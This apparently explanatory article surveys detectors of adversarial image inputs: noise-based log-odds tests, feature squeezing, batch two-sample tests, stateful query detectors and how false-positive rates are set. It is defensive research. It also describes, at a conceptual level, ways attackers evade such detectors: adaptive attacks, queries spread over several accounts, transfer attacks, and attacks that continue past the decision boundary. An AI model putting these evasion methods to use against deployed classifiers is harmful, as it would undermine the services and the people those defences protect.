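# Detecting adversarial examples with feature-space statistics and the false-positive trade-off

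## What does a detector of adversarial inputs decide?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. One defence is to add a detector, which leaves the network unchanged. The network still classifies the input, and the detector either passes it or flags it as a suspected attack. The operator can then reject a flagged input, hand it to a person or block the sender. Many detectors use the numbers that the network computes while classifying the input, and a large group of these detectors add random noise to the input and measure how much those numbers change.

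### Classifiers, features and small changes

An image classifier does its work in two stages. A feature extractor, which makes up nearly the whole network, turns the image $x$ into a vector of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features. A simple last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, write the logit of class $y$ as

$$f_y(x) = \langle w_y, \phi(x) \rangle,$$

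the inner product of the features with a weight vector that belongs to the class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The difference between two logits, $f_z(x) - f_y(x)$, is the log-odds of class $z$ against class $y$. When $y$ is the predicted class, the log-odds are negative for every rival $z$, and an attack succeeds once it pushes one of them above zero. A final function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest of these is the "confidence" that commercial services report. One pass through the network therefore yields features, logits, probabilities and a label, each less detailed than the one before.

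The attacker starts from a clean input $x$ that the classifier labels correctly and searches for a change $\delta$ that alters the label while $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm measures the size of the change. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) lists three common norms. The maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$) is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker may alter every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, and $\ell_0$ is the number of altered pixels, however much each one changed. Budgets in different norms are therefore not directly comparable, even when the numbers are equal. All three norms are substitutes for the requirement that the change not mislead a person looking at the picture, which nobody can compute.

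The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked the image classifier GoogLeNet with an altered photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The attack had a maximum-norm budget of 0.007, meaning it could change each pixel value by at most that much. This is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. According to the radiology survey *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the pictures, the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, and a human sees no difference between the two.

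Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how small changes to an input can have a large effect on the output. Suppose the input has $n$ numbers and the weights on them have average magnitude $m$. Moving each number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the weighted sum by $\epsilon m n$, while the maximum norm of the change stays at $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such numbers, so even a small $\epsilon$ can change the sum substantially.

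Tests of detectors often use three attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard many-step attack with a fixed limit on how much the input can change. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. AutoAttack combines four attacks and is a common benchmark. In their usual form, all three target only the classifier. An attacker who knows how the detector works can target the classifier and detector together, so a detector that catches ordinary PGD images may do much worse against that attacker.

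### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

Most detectors reduce the input to a single score $S(x)$ and flag the input when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In the language of statistics this is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the input is clean, and a flag rejects it. The detector can err by flagging a clean input (a false positive, or Type I error) or by passing an adversarial one (a miss, or Type II error). Two rates describe its behaviour:

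$$\text{false-positive rate} = \Pr[S(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ clean}]$$

$$\text{detection rate} = \Pr[S(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ adversarial}]$$

The second rate depends on what counts as adversarial. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Xu and colleagues also separate successful attacks from failed ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their detector caught 98.15% of the successful attacks and 20% of the failed ones, so a pooled rate would not have shown how well it detected either kind.

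A detection rate also means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a detection rate of at least 98.8% on ImageNet. It also reports a false-positive rate "under 55%" at the largest budget, so its detectors could be flagging half of the clean images there.

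Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting one against the other for all thresholds gives the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, and the area under it is called the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC is a convenient summary, but it can be misleading because it averages over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and no operator would tolerate most of those rates. Two invented detectors illustrate this, with ROC curves made of straight lines between the values shown.

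| Detector | Detection rate at 1% false positives | at 10% | at 50% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 85% | 96% | 0.930 |
| B | 13% | 95% | 98% | 0.930 |

Detector A scores most adversarial inputs above practically all clean ones, but scores the rest much like clean inputs. Detector B gives nearly all adversarial inputs fairly high scores, but gives a few per cent of clean inputs even higher ones. B is the better choice for an operator who can accept a 10% false-positive rate, but at 1% it misses 87% of attacks. This barely affects the AUC, because the part of the ROC plot below a 1% false-positive rate has an area of at most 0.01. A detector could miss every attack at those rates and still reach an AUC of 0.99.

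Real detectors can also have a high AUC yet miss many attacks at a low false-positive rate. The one that Xu and colleagues tested on MNIST had an AUC of 99.44%. It caught 98.15% of successful attacks at a false-positive rate of 3.98%, but only 78.75% when they raised the threshold to bring false positives down to 0.40%. Wan and Yang point out that at a strict setting, a few high-scoring clean inputs determine the threshold, and how well the detector separates most of the data hardly matters. If a clean image scores above an attack, any threshold that lets the image through also lets the attack through. Wan and Yang therefore compute the AUC only over false-positive rates from 0 to 0.1% and rescale it. *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports the detection rate at 1% false positives, because security work needs few false alarms, and also reports the false-positive rate at 95% detection. How strict the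 setting has to be depends on how rare attacks are.

### One input, a batch, or a stream of queries

The detector described so far judges one input at a time, and how well it does so depends on what the defender can see. The network's owner can read the features in its inner layers, as Wan and Yang do during the same pass that classifies the input. The test by Roth and colleagues needs only the log-odds. An outside firm guarding someone else's commercial service sees less. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*. Their defender submits images through the service's interface and receives labels and confidence scores, but cannot see the network or its training data. Some detectors use only the labels, adding noise to the image and checking whether its label changes, but this takes more queries. Shen and colleagues count about a thousand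 queries per image for a detector of this kind, and two for their own, which also uses the confidence scores.

A defender can also judge a whole batch. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a two-sample test. The defender keeps a reference set $X$ of clean inputs, drawn from a distribution $P$, and collects a batch $Y$ of incoming inputs, drawn from an unknown distribution $Q$. The null hypothesis is $P = Q$. A statistic $T(X, Y)$ measures the distance between the two sets, usually in the features of the network's next-to-last layer, so the defender needs access to those features as well as clean data. The defender then pools both sets, splits the pool at random many times, recomputes $T$ for each split and sets the threshold at the value that only a share $\alpha$ of the splits exceed. The false-positive rate is the share of clean *batches* that raise an alarm, and the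 test keeps it at $\alpha$.

An alarm of this sort indicates that something is wrong with the batch, but it doesn't identify which inputs are to blame. It also doesn't establish that an attack took place, because the test checks whether two distributions are equal, and a harmless change in the traffic, such as a new camera, can make them differ. Detection is also harder with small batches. When Zhou and colleagues ran an existing test of this type on adversarial batches, it caught 91% of those with 100 inputs, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20.

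In the third setting, the defender compares each new query with stored earlier ones. This can help expose an attacker who cannot see inside the network (a "black-box" attacker), because such an attacker often has to find the right change by trial, sending the service one near-copy of an image after another. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, observed that earlier defences had judged every input on its own, and proposed keeping a history of queries to detect the search itself. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual parts of such a stateful detector: the classifier, a feature extractor with a distance measure, a store of past queries and a threshold. If a new query is too close to any stored one, the system rejects it or bans the account. The defender sees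 every query in full and chooses the extractor, which can be an encoder built only to measure similarity. The basic comparison uses neither the classifier's features nor its scores.

Here, false positives come instead from clean images that resemble other clean images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that this happens unexpectedly often, enough to make comparing single pairs unstable. Attackers can also hide their queries among innocent ones or spread them over several accounts, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) includes both tactics in its threat model. No threshold can catch an attacker who builds the adversarial example on a different network and sends only the finished version to the service, once, because no near-copies precede it. Shen and colleagues report that detectors based on query history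 fail completely in that case.

### Two beginnings in 2017

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the batch test in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that adversarial inputs cannot follow the distribution that the classifier learned, since it would then label them correctly. Even if this argument is right, it doesn't establish how many inputs a test needs to detect the difference, so they measured that number. Their statistic, applied to the raw inputs, was the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's average on one sample and its average on the other, over all functions in a chosen class. They ran the test 200 times for each batch size and considered detection confident only if all 200 runs rejected the null hypothesis. Fifty inputs were enough for most combinations of data and model. On MNIST, one attack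 that alters few pixels required 100 inputs, and another, which changed a single pixel on average, was not detected.

To detect individual adversarial inputs, Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for them. Adversarial examples made up a third of each training batch. On MNIST, the retrained network assigned 99.9% of the images from a one-step gradient attack to the new class, while accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On an Android malware dataset, retraining did not improve accuracy under attack, but the attacker had to change more features.

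Xu and colleagues considered group statistics of little practical use, precisely because they cannot single out an input. Their alternative, feature squeezing, compares the network's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. One way to simplify is to reduce the number of brightness levels. For $i$ bits, the defender multiplies each pixel value (between 0 and 1) by $2^i - 1$, rounds to a whole number and divides again. Another is smoothing, which replaces each pixel by the median of its neighbours or by an average over similar patches elsewhere in the picture. If $g(x)$ denotes the vector of class probabilities, the score is

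$$S(x) = \| g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \|_1 .$$

The score runs from 0, when simplifying the image changes nothing, to 2, when the network is certain of one class before and certain of another after. Simplifying is expected to remove a finely tuned perturbation but leave the content of a clean image alone. Because different simplifications undo different attacks, the detector applies several and keeps the largest score. The drawback is that a clean image is also scored by whichever simplification damages it most.

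Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean training images exceeded it, which gave 0.0029 for MNIST and 1.2128 for ImageNet. The thresholds differ because simplifying a clean digit barely changes the prediction, while simplifying some clean photographs overturns it. The method needs only the network's output probabilities and one extra pass per simplified copy, without features or adversarial examples to learn from. Two years later, Roth and colleagues cited both lines of work as predecessors of their detector, which adds random noise to the input.

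## Why does added noise expose some adversarial inputs?

Randomly shifting every pixel of a clean photograph by a few brightness levels rarely changes the label an image classifier gives it, although an attacker can nearly always find a change of the same size that does. Earlier defences added noise to a suspicious image in the hope that the classifier would return to the correct label. Roth and colleagues considered this impractical with unstructured noise, because enough noise to restore the labels usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs too much. Their detector instead measures how far the log-odds move when noise is added, and towards which class, so it doesn't need the label to change.

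### The log-odds test

Write $f_{y,z}(x)$ for the log-odds of a rival class $z$ against the predicted class $y$. The defender adds a random vector $\eta$ to the input and records the change:

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x) = \langle w_z - w_y,\; \phi(x+\eta) - \phi(x) \rangle .$$

A positive value means the noise moved the input towards class $z$. The second expression follows because the logits are linear in the features. The noise changes the whole feature vector, but only the part of that change along $w_z - w_y$, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, affects the log-odds.

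Clean inputs shift too. A classifier usually becomes a little less certain under noise, so the log-odds of its rivals tend to rise slightly. The size of the rise depends on the pair of classes, since a network may confuse cats with dogs much more readily than cats with lorries. The defender therefore measures what is normal for each pair on clean training images of class $y$:

$$\mu_{y,z} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,[\,g_{y,z}(x,\eta)\,], \qquad s_{y,z}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,[\,(g_{y,z}(x,\eta) - \mu_{y,z})^2\,].$$

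For a new input, the defender averages the shift over many noise draws and expresses it in standard deviations from the clean mean:

$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}[\,g_{y,z}(x,\eta)\,] - \mu_{y,z}}{s_{y,z}} .$$

Each pair has its own threshold $\tau_{y,z}$. The detector flags the input if at least one rival reaches its threshold:

$$\max_{z \neq y} \{\, \bar g_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z} \,\} \ge 0 .$$

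A detector can also use the same numbers to suggest a corrected label, the class with the largest $\bar g_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}$. Roth and colleagues set this quantity to zero for the predicted class, so an input that exceeds no threshold keeps its label.

As an invented example, suppose the network labels an image "cat". Without noise, the log-odds are −6.0 for "dog" and −7.0 for "frog". With noise they average −3.6 and −6.4, so the shifts are 2.4 and 0.6. On clean images labelled "cat", both pairs have a mean shift of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standardised scores are

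$$\frac{2.4 - 0.4}{0.5} = 4.0 \;\text{ for "dog"}, \qquad \frac{0.6 - 0.4}{0.5} = 0.4 \;\text{ for "frog"}.$$

With a threshold of 2.5 for each pair, the detector flags the image and suggests "dog". The average log-odds are still well below zero, so a detector that only checked whether the label changed would probably have missed it. Standardising also matters, because if clean cats had shifted towards "dog" by 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0, the same shift of 2.4 would have scored only 0.5.

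A defender has to find the thresholds for these scores by experiment. Although the scores resemble ordinary z-scores, the normal distribution does not give their false-positive rate correctly. The standard deviation $s_{y,z}$ includes variation between images and variation between noise draws on the same image. Averaging over many draws removes most of the variation between draws from the score, but $s_{y,z}$ still includes it, so the scores of clean images vary less than the formula suggests.

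Roth and colleagues used held-out clean and adversarial images to choose the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate at a false-positive rate below 1%. They describe the test as independent of the attack. This is true of its formulas, but the choice of thresholds depends partly on the adversarial images. Clean images alone would be enough to set a single threshold. However, CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 90 ordered class pairs, each with its own threshold. Many combinations of these thresholds give the same false-positive rate, and the adversarial images help to choose among them.

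The experiments used uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian noise at several magnitudes, with 256 draws for each combination of distribution and magnitude. The test made a separate decision for each combination, then took a majority vote. Each draw requires another pass through the network, so computation grows in proportion to the number of draws. Using only the best combination, with fewer draws, made the test about ten times faster without a large loss in performance.

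### Why the shifts do not cancel

Noise has no preferred direction, so its effects might be expected to average out. A Taylor expansion shows which part does and which part does not. Roth and colleagues do not derive their test this way, and the expansion is only an explanatory approximation for a smooth score. Write $h(x)$ for the log-odds of one fixed class pair. For small noise,

$$h(x+\eta) \approx h(x) + \nabla h(x)^{\top}\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top} H(x)\,\eta ,$$

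where $\nabla h$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If $\eta$ is Gaussian and each of its entries has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the others, then

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x+\eta) - h(x)] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta h(x), \qquad \operatorname{Var}[h(x+\eta) - h(x)] \approx \sigma^2 \,\|\nabla h(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The Laplacian $\Delta h$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $h$ with respect to each input coordinate. The gradient term raises the log-odds as often as it lowers them, so it contributes to the variance but not to the mean. Curvature, however, can shift the mean. At the bottom of a dip, a step in either direction raises the log-odds, so random noise raises them on average. The mean shift therefore measures how far the log-odds at $x$ lie below their average around $x$.

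An attack lowers the log-odds of the true class against the wrong one by adjusting thousands of pixel values together to fit one particular image. Random noise disrupts part of this fit, so the log-odds partly recover. This suggests that the Laplacian of the log-odds tends to be positive at adversarial inputs, but the argument is heuristic. An attack with a fixed budget may stop at the edge of the permitted region while the log-odds are still falling, and the Laplacian may not be positive there.

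The expansion also explains why classifiers can withstand random noise and still be fooled by attacks. Suppose an attacker and a random process each move an input of $d$ numbers by a Euclidean distance $r$. The attacker can follow the gradient and change the log-odds by about $r\,\|\nabla h\|_2$, while a random step typically changes them by only $r\,\|\nabla h\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the random step is about 55 times weaker. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 390 times weaker.

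Even slight curvature can matter, because every coordinate contributes to the mean shift. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of scale $\sigma = 0.05$ and an average second derivative of 0.5, each coordinate adds about 0.0006 on average, so all 3,072 together add about 1.9. Averaging over $N$ draws keeps this shift and divides the random part, of size $\sigma\|\nabla h\|_2$, by $\sqrt{N}$. With 256 draws, the random part shrinks to a sixteenth of its original size.

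One difficulty is that many networks are not smooth. Those built from rectified linear units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones by zero, are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and all their curvature sits in the creases between the linear pieces. An exact formula avoids the problem. Let $h_t(x)$ be the average of $h$ around $x$ under Gaussian noise of variance $t$. Then

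$$\mathbb{E}[h(x+\eta)] - h(x) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\sigma^2} \Delta h_t(x)\, dt .$$

The smoothed function $h_t$ has second derivatives even where the log-odds have creases, and the integral adds up its curvature at every scale up to that of the noise. The result therefore depends on the shape of the log-odds, including those creases, across the region the noise reaches, rather than on the curvature at a single point.

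There is separate evidence that curvature near images is systematic. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, examined the decision boundary, the surface on which the logits of two classes are equal. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images they found the nearest boundary point and computed the curvature there in each direction $v$ along the surface:

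$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^{\top} H v}{\|v\|_2^2\,\|\nabla h\|_2} .$$

The decision boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. In both networks tested, negative curvatures outweighed positive ones, so their sum was not zero, which is required for a non-zero mean shift. Fawzi and colleagues then used this asymmetry to distinguish clean images from slightly perturbed ones.

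They also found that different images share many of the curved directions, and that attacks make heavy use of them. When they projected perturbations onto the space spanned by 200 shared directions, adversarial perturbations kept 60% to 64% of their length, compared with 25% for random ones. However, the measurements describe boundary points near clean images, so they do not give the Laplacian at the adversarial inputs that the log-odds test examines.

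### What surrounds an adversarial input

Roth and colleagues moved clean images by steps of about the same length along the adversarial direction and along random directions, then measured how the features changed. The adversarial steps changed the features far more, and much more of the change lay along the difference between the true class's weights and the wrong class's weights.

A gradient attack should push the features roughly along $w_z - w_{y^*}$. If an attacker could edit the features directly, this would be the best direction for turning class $y^*$ into class $z$, since any orthogonal component leaves the log-odds between the two classes unchanged. The attacker can only edit pixels, but by the chain rule, the loss gradient with respect to the pixels is the transposed Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels, multiplied by the loss gradient with respect to the features.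 While the true class still dominates, the feature gradient is close to $w_{y^*} - w_z$, so each step down the loss moves the features in roughly the opposite direction.

In the measurement closest to the test itself, Roth and colleagues added noise to adversarial and clean images. On adversarial images, the noise moved the features back along the weight difference between the wrong class and the true one. On clean images, even the largest alignment between the feature shift and any weight difference was smaller.

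A simple identity makes this plausible. Adding noise to an adversarial input gives the same image as adding the attacker's perturbation to a noisy clean one:

$$(x^* + \delta) + \eta = (x^* + \eta) + \delta .$$

The classifier handles $x^* + \eta$ almost as well as the clean input $x^*$. However, the attacker designed the perturbation $\delta$ for $x^*$. If $\delta$ relies on details of that one image, it will work less well on the noisy version, and the log-odds will move back towards the true class. A perturbation that works equally well on all noisy versions would not cause this shift, and an informed attacker can search for one.

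Roth and colleagues mapped the region around adversarial inputs by averaging the probability of the true class over many planes, each containing the adversarial direction and a random direction at right angles to it. In the averaged map, the adversarial input lies inside a narrow "adversarial cone", with the true class on either side. Random noise in a high-dimensional space is mostly at right angles to the adversarial direction, so noise of the right size tends to move the input out of the cone. Because the map is an average, it doesn't show that every adversarial input has a cone around it.

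Noise could in principle push an adversarial input towards any class, but it favours the original one. The adversarial image is much closer to its original than to any other image in the training or test set. With PGD at a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, the distance to the original was 0.075 times the distance to the nearest other image. The ratio was 0.039 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.021 at 2/255, so it mostly reflects the size of the budget. This closeness makes the original class the most likely neighbour, but it doesn't explain why random steps lead there.

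In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) searched outwards from each CIFAR-10 image along 1,000 random orthogonal directions and recorded the first new class they met in each. Around adversarial images, most directions tended to lead to the same class. This was clearest for low-confidence CW examples, which barely cross the decision boundary, and for these the class was typically the image's original one.

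Noise doesn't always restore the label. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, small to moderate noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other rival class, but on average the true class never became the most probable. The outcome also depends on the attack, as the results were mixed when He and colleagues tested an existing defence that takes a majority vote over 100 copies of the image with random noise added. For low-confidence CW examples, voting raised accuracy from 0% to 95% on MNIST and from 0% to 71% on CIFAR-10. For the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step along the sign of the gradient, voting raised accuracy from 9% to 16% on MNIST and lowered it from 17% to 16% on CIFAR-10. Voting registers only the noisy copies whose label changes, while the log-odds test can also use changes in the class scores that are too small to change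 the label, as in the example of the cat and the dog.

### Results against attackers who ignore the detector

For their main tests, Roth and colleagues used PGD with 20 steps and the smallest budget at which nearly every attack succeeded, which was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier but did not account for the detector. WideResNet is a standard high-accuracy network, CNN7 and CNN4 are plainer networks with seven and four layers, and the five ImageNet networks are widely used pretrained models.

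| Dataset | Network | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN7 | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN4 | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

These detection rates are high and the false-positive rates are low, but two of the eight networks exceeded the 1% false-positive rate that the thresholds were meant to guarantee. Thresholds fitted on one set of images therefore did not carry over perfectly to another. The many class pairs make false positives harder to control, since each extra comparison can produce another one.

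Correcting the labels worked nearly as well as detecting the attacks. To correct them, Roth and colleagues trained a small logistic classifier for each predicted class, using the standardised scores of all the rival classes as inputs. PGD had reduced WideResNet's accuracy from 96.2% to 2.6%. With the correction, accuracy was 92.7% on attacked images and 96.0% on clean ones. The correction raised CNN7's accuracy on attacked images from 3.9% to 89.5% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by only 0.2 percentage points. The logistic classifiers learn from PGD examples, so this part of the method depends on the attack.

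Changing the attack reduced performance only moderately. On CNN7, the test detected 96.1% of $\ell_2$-limited PGD examples, with 1.0% false positives. It detected 91.6% of $\ell_2$ CW examples, but with 4.8% false positives, because Roth and colleagues had relaxed the false-positive target to 5% for these experiments. Corrected accuracy on the CW examples was 77.9%. Performance drops more when an attacker averages the attack over the detector's noise.

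### Are adversarial inputs simply closer to the boundary?

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve cones or curvature, is that some adversarial inputs lie very close to a decision boundary. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just after the label flips, so almost any disturbance could push the result back across the boundary, while a clean input lies farther away. Shen and colleagues give this as the reason noise affects adversarial inputs more, and Zhou and colleagues also assume that such inputs tend to lie near boundaries.

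Roth and colleagues tested whether adversarial inputs lie closer to the decision boundary than clean ones and found that they lie farther away. They measured the distance with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest path to the nearest boundary, and added a search to locate the crossing precisely. The mean $\ell_2$ distance was 0.37 for adversarial inputs and 0.27 for clean ones. They also followed the straight line from each clean image to its adversarial version. On average, the label changed 43% of the way along, so more than half of the perturbation lay beyond the boundary. They concluded that a trivial difference in distance could not explain why their test works.

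Other measurements support the simpler explanation. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared 100 clean images per dataset with adversarial versions, using the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change that would alter the label. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.385 for clean images, 0.274 for FGSM examples, 0.033 for the basic iterative method (BIM, a close relative of PGD) and 0.0005 for CW. By this estimate, CW examples were 770 times closer to a decision boundary than clean images.

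Shen and colleagues also measured distances to the decision boundary, using ResNet-50 and AutoAttack examples. They moved outwards from each input along 1,000 random directions until the label changed in one of them. The clean input was farther from a boundary than its adversarial version in 96% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 95% on ImageNet. They use these figures to support a theorem about the shortest distance to the boundary in any direction, which DeepFool approximates and which is a different quantity from the distance along random directions.

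For a flat boundary, the two distances differ by a predictable factor. Suppose the boundary lies at distance $D$ from an input with $d$ coordinates. A random direction is usually almost parallel to the boundary and meets it, if at all, at a typical distance of about $D\sqrt{d}$. The best-aligned of 1,000 random directions points towards the boundary about three times more directly than a typical one, so for a CIFAR-10 image it reaches the boundary at roughly $17D$. This factor is nearly the same for every input of that size, so with flat boundaries both methods would rank clean and adversarial inputs in the same order. With curved boundaries the order can differ. A clean input may have a boundary very close by in a few directions and none nearby in most others. An adversarial input may be slightly farther from its nearest boundary but have boundaries at moderate distances in many directions.

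Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, built a detector on two properties of clean images. They argue that clean images lie close to a decision boundary, since a gradient attack reaches one quickly, but that random noise rarely pushes them across it. They tested both properties on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-101. They measured closeness by counting the gradient steps needed to change the label, and the response to noise by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities.

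The attack in this experiment aimed to swap the probabilities of the true class and the wrong class, not to maximize confidence in the wrong class. When the attacker ignored the detector, the response to noise separated adversarial images from clean ones, but the number of gradient steps did not. The number of steps is only a rough measure of distance to a boundary, but this is still the most direct evidence that noise can expose an adversarial input that is no closer to a boundary than a clean one.

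The evidence from Zhou and colleagues is less direct. With a two-dimensional toy classifier, they moved points closer to the boundary while keeping their spread fixed. Their noise statistic, which compares how the features of clean and suspect inputs vary under Gaussian noise, rose from zero at a distance of 0.5 to 1.64 at 0.02. Being near a boundary can therefore be enough to make features unstable under noise. For real attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, they computed the distance in feature space,

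$$\min_{c \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_c(x)}{\|w_y - w_c\|_2} .$$

Zhou and colleagues found that FGSM examples lay closer to a decision boundary than examples from the other attacks they tested, and were also the easiest for the noise statistic to detect. They did not report how far clean inputs lay from a boundary.

### How far past the boundary the attack goes

Differences in attack strength could explain much of this disagreement. Low-confidence CW examples should lie almost on the boundary, because that attack minimises the change to the input. The BIM variant that Zhao and colleagues used stops as soon as the label changes, so its examples should also lie near the boundary. Roth and colleagues ran PGD for a fixed 20 steps, which took it well beyond the boundary. FGSM takes a single step of fixed size and may overshoot. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements, FGSM examples were the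 closest to clean images, with a ratio of only 1.4 and widely overlapping confidence intervals. He and colleagues found a similar order along random directions, with CW examples nearest to a boundary, FGSM examples farther away, and clean images the most robust.

Attack strength doesn't explain everything. On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues found that FGSM examples were about 33 times closer to a boundary than clean digits, even though FGSM doesn't stop at the boundary there either. The studies also use different networks, attacks and definitions of distance, any of which could affect the comparison.

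Closeness to the boundary also affects some detectors more than others. The log-odds test subtracts the starting value $f_{y,z}(x)$, so a small margin does not in itself raise the score. But a detector that uses probabilities or labels will respond strongly to any input near a boundary, including a clean image that is hard to classify. In a two-class problem, for example, a shift of 2.4 that takes the log-odds from −6.0 to −3.6 raises the rival class's probability from 0.2% to 2.7%, while the same shift from −1.2 to 1.2 raises it from 23% to 77% and changes the label.

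Some detectors of adversarial text depend on how close an input is to the decision boundary. *ADDMU* (2022) reports that two leading detectors mainly picked out inputs whose two most likely classes had similar probabilities. To remove this cue, the paper's attack continued after the label changed, until the wrong class reached a chosen probability. Both detectors did worse than random guessing on the resulting examples, so an attacker could defeat them without knowing how they worked.

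The log-odds test behaved differently when Roth and colleagues made the attack stronger. Its detection rate stayed nearly constant between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps and rose with the perturbation budget. When they deleted random parts of the perturbation, the rate was higher the more of it they kept. If closeness to the boundary were the main reason for detection, stronger attacks should have been harder to detect. Part of the rise may be due to weak attacks failing more often, since a failed attack leaves less to detect. The nearly constant rate across step counts is harder to explain by closeness.

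Attack strength may explain the conflicting distances, but this is still a conjecture. None of these groups measured the shortest distance, the distance along random directions and the log-odds shift on the same images while gradually strengthening one attack. If the conjecture is right, the shortest distance for adversarial inputs would start near zero and exceed that of clean inputs as the attack grew stronger. If the log-odds test detects curvature, the mean shift towards the true class would remain large throughout.

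## What kind of noise should a detector add, and how much?

Doubling the scale $\sigma$ of weak Gaussian noise makes the average shift in the log-odds about four times as large for both clean and adversarial inputs. If the noise is too weak, it doesn't disrupt the attacker's perturbation, and the adversarial input behaves much like a clean one. If the noise is too strong, it also changes the predictions for clean inputs, which causes false positives. The useful strengths lie in between and depend on the network, the images and the attack.

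In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) tested Gaussian noise on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. They tried standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.05, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and took the median change in the prediction over eight noisy copies. The best single setting was 0.03, though the best setting for individual combinations of network and image type ranged from 0.02 to 0.05. Against DeepFool, which makes especially small changes, the best setting was 0.01 for every network. The attacks in this study stopped as soon as the label changed, so the adversarial images probably lay close to a decision boundary. An attack that continued past that point might have required stronger noise.

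*DIGN* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a defence that uses noise to classify attacked images correctly rather than to detect them. On both datasets in the comparison, accuracy under a PGD attack was highest at $\sigma = 0.1$ and lower with weaker or stronger noise.

### The tolerance gap

Shen and colleagues make the constraint precise in the design of their detector, Falcon. Take an input $x$ and a noise pattern $n$, and add the pattern at increasing strength, so that the noisy input is $x + \sigma n$. The tolerance of $x$ is the largest $\sigma$ that leaves its label unchanged. For a clean input $x$ and its adversarial version $x + \delta$, the tolerance gap is

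$$\text{TG} = \sigma_{\text{clean}} - \sigma_{\text{adv}} .$$

If the gap is positive, any noise strength between the two tolerances changes the adversarial label but not the clean one. Shen and colleagues call noise in this range constructive.

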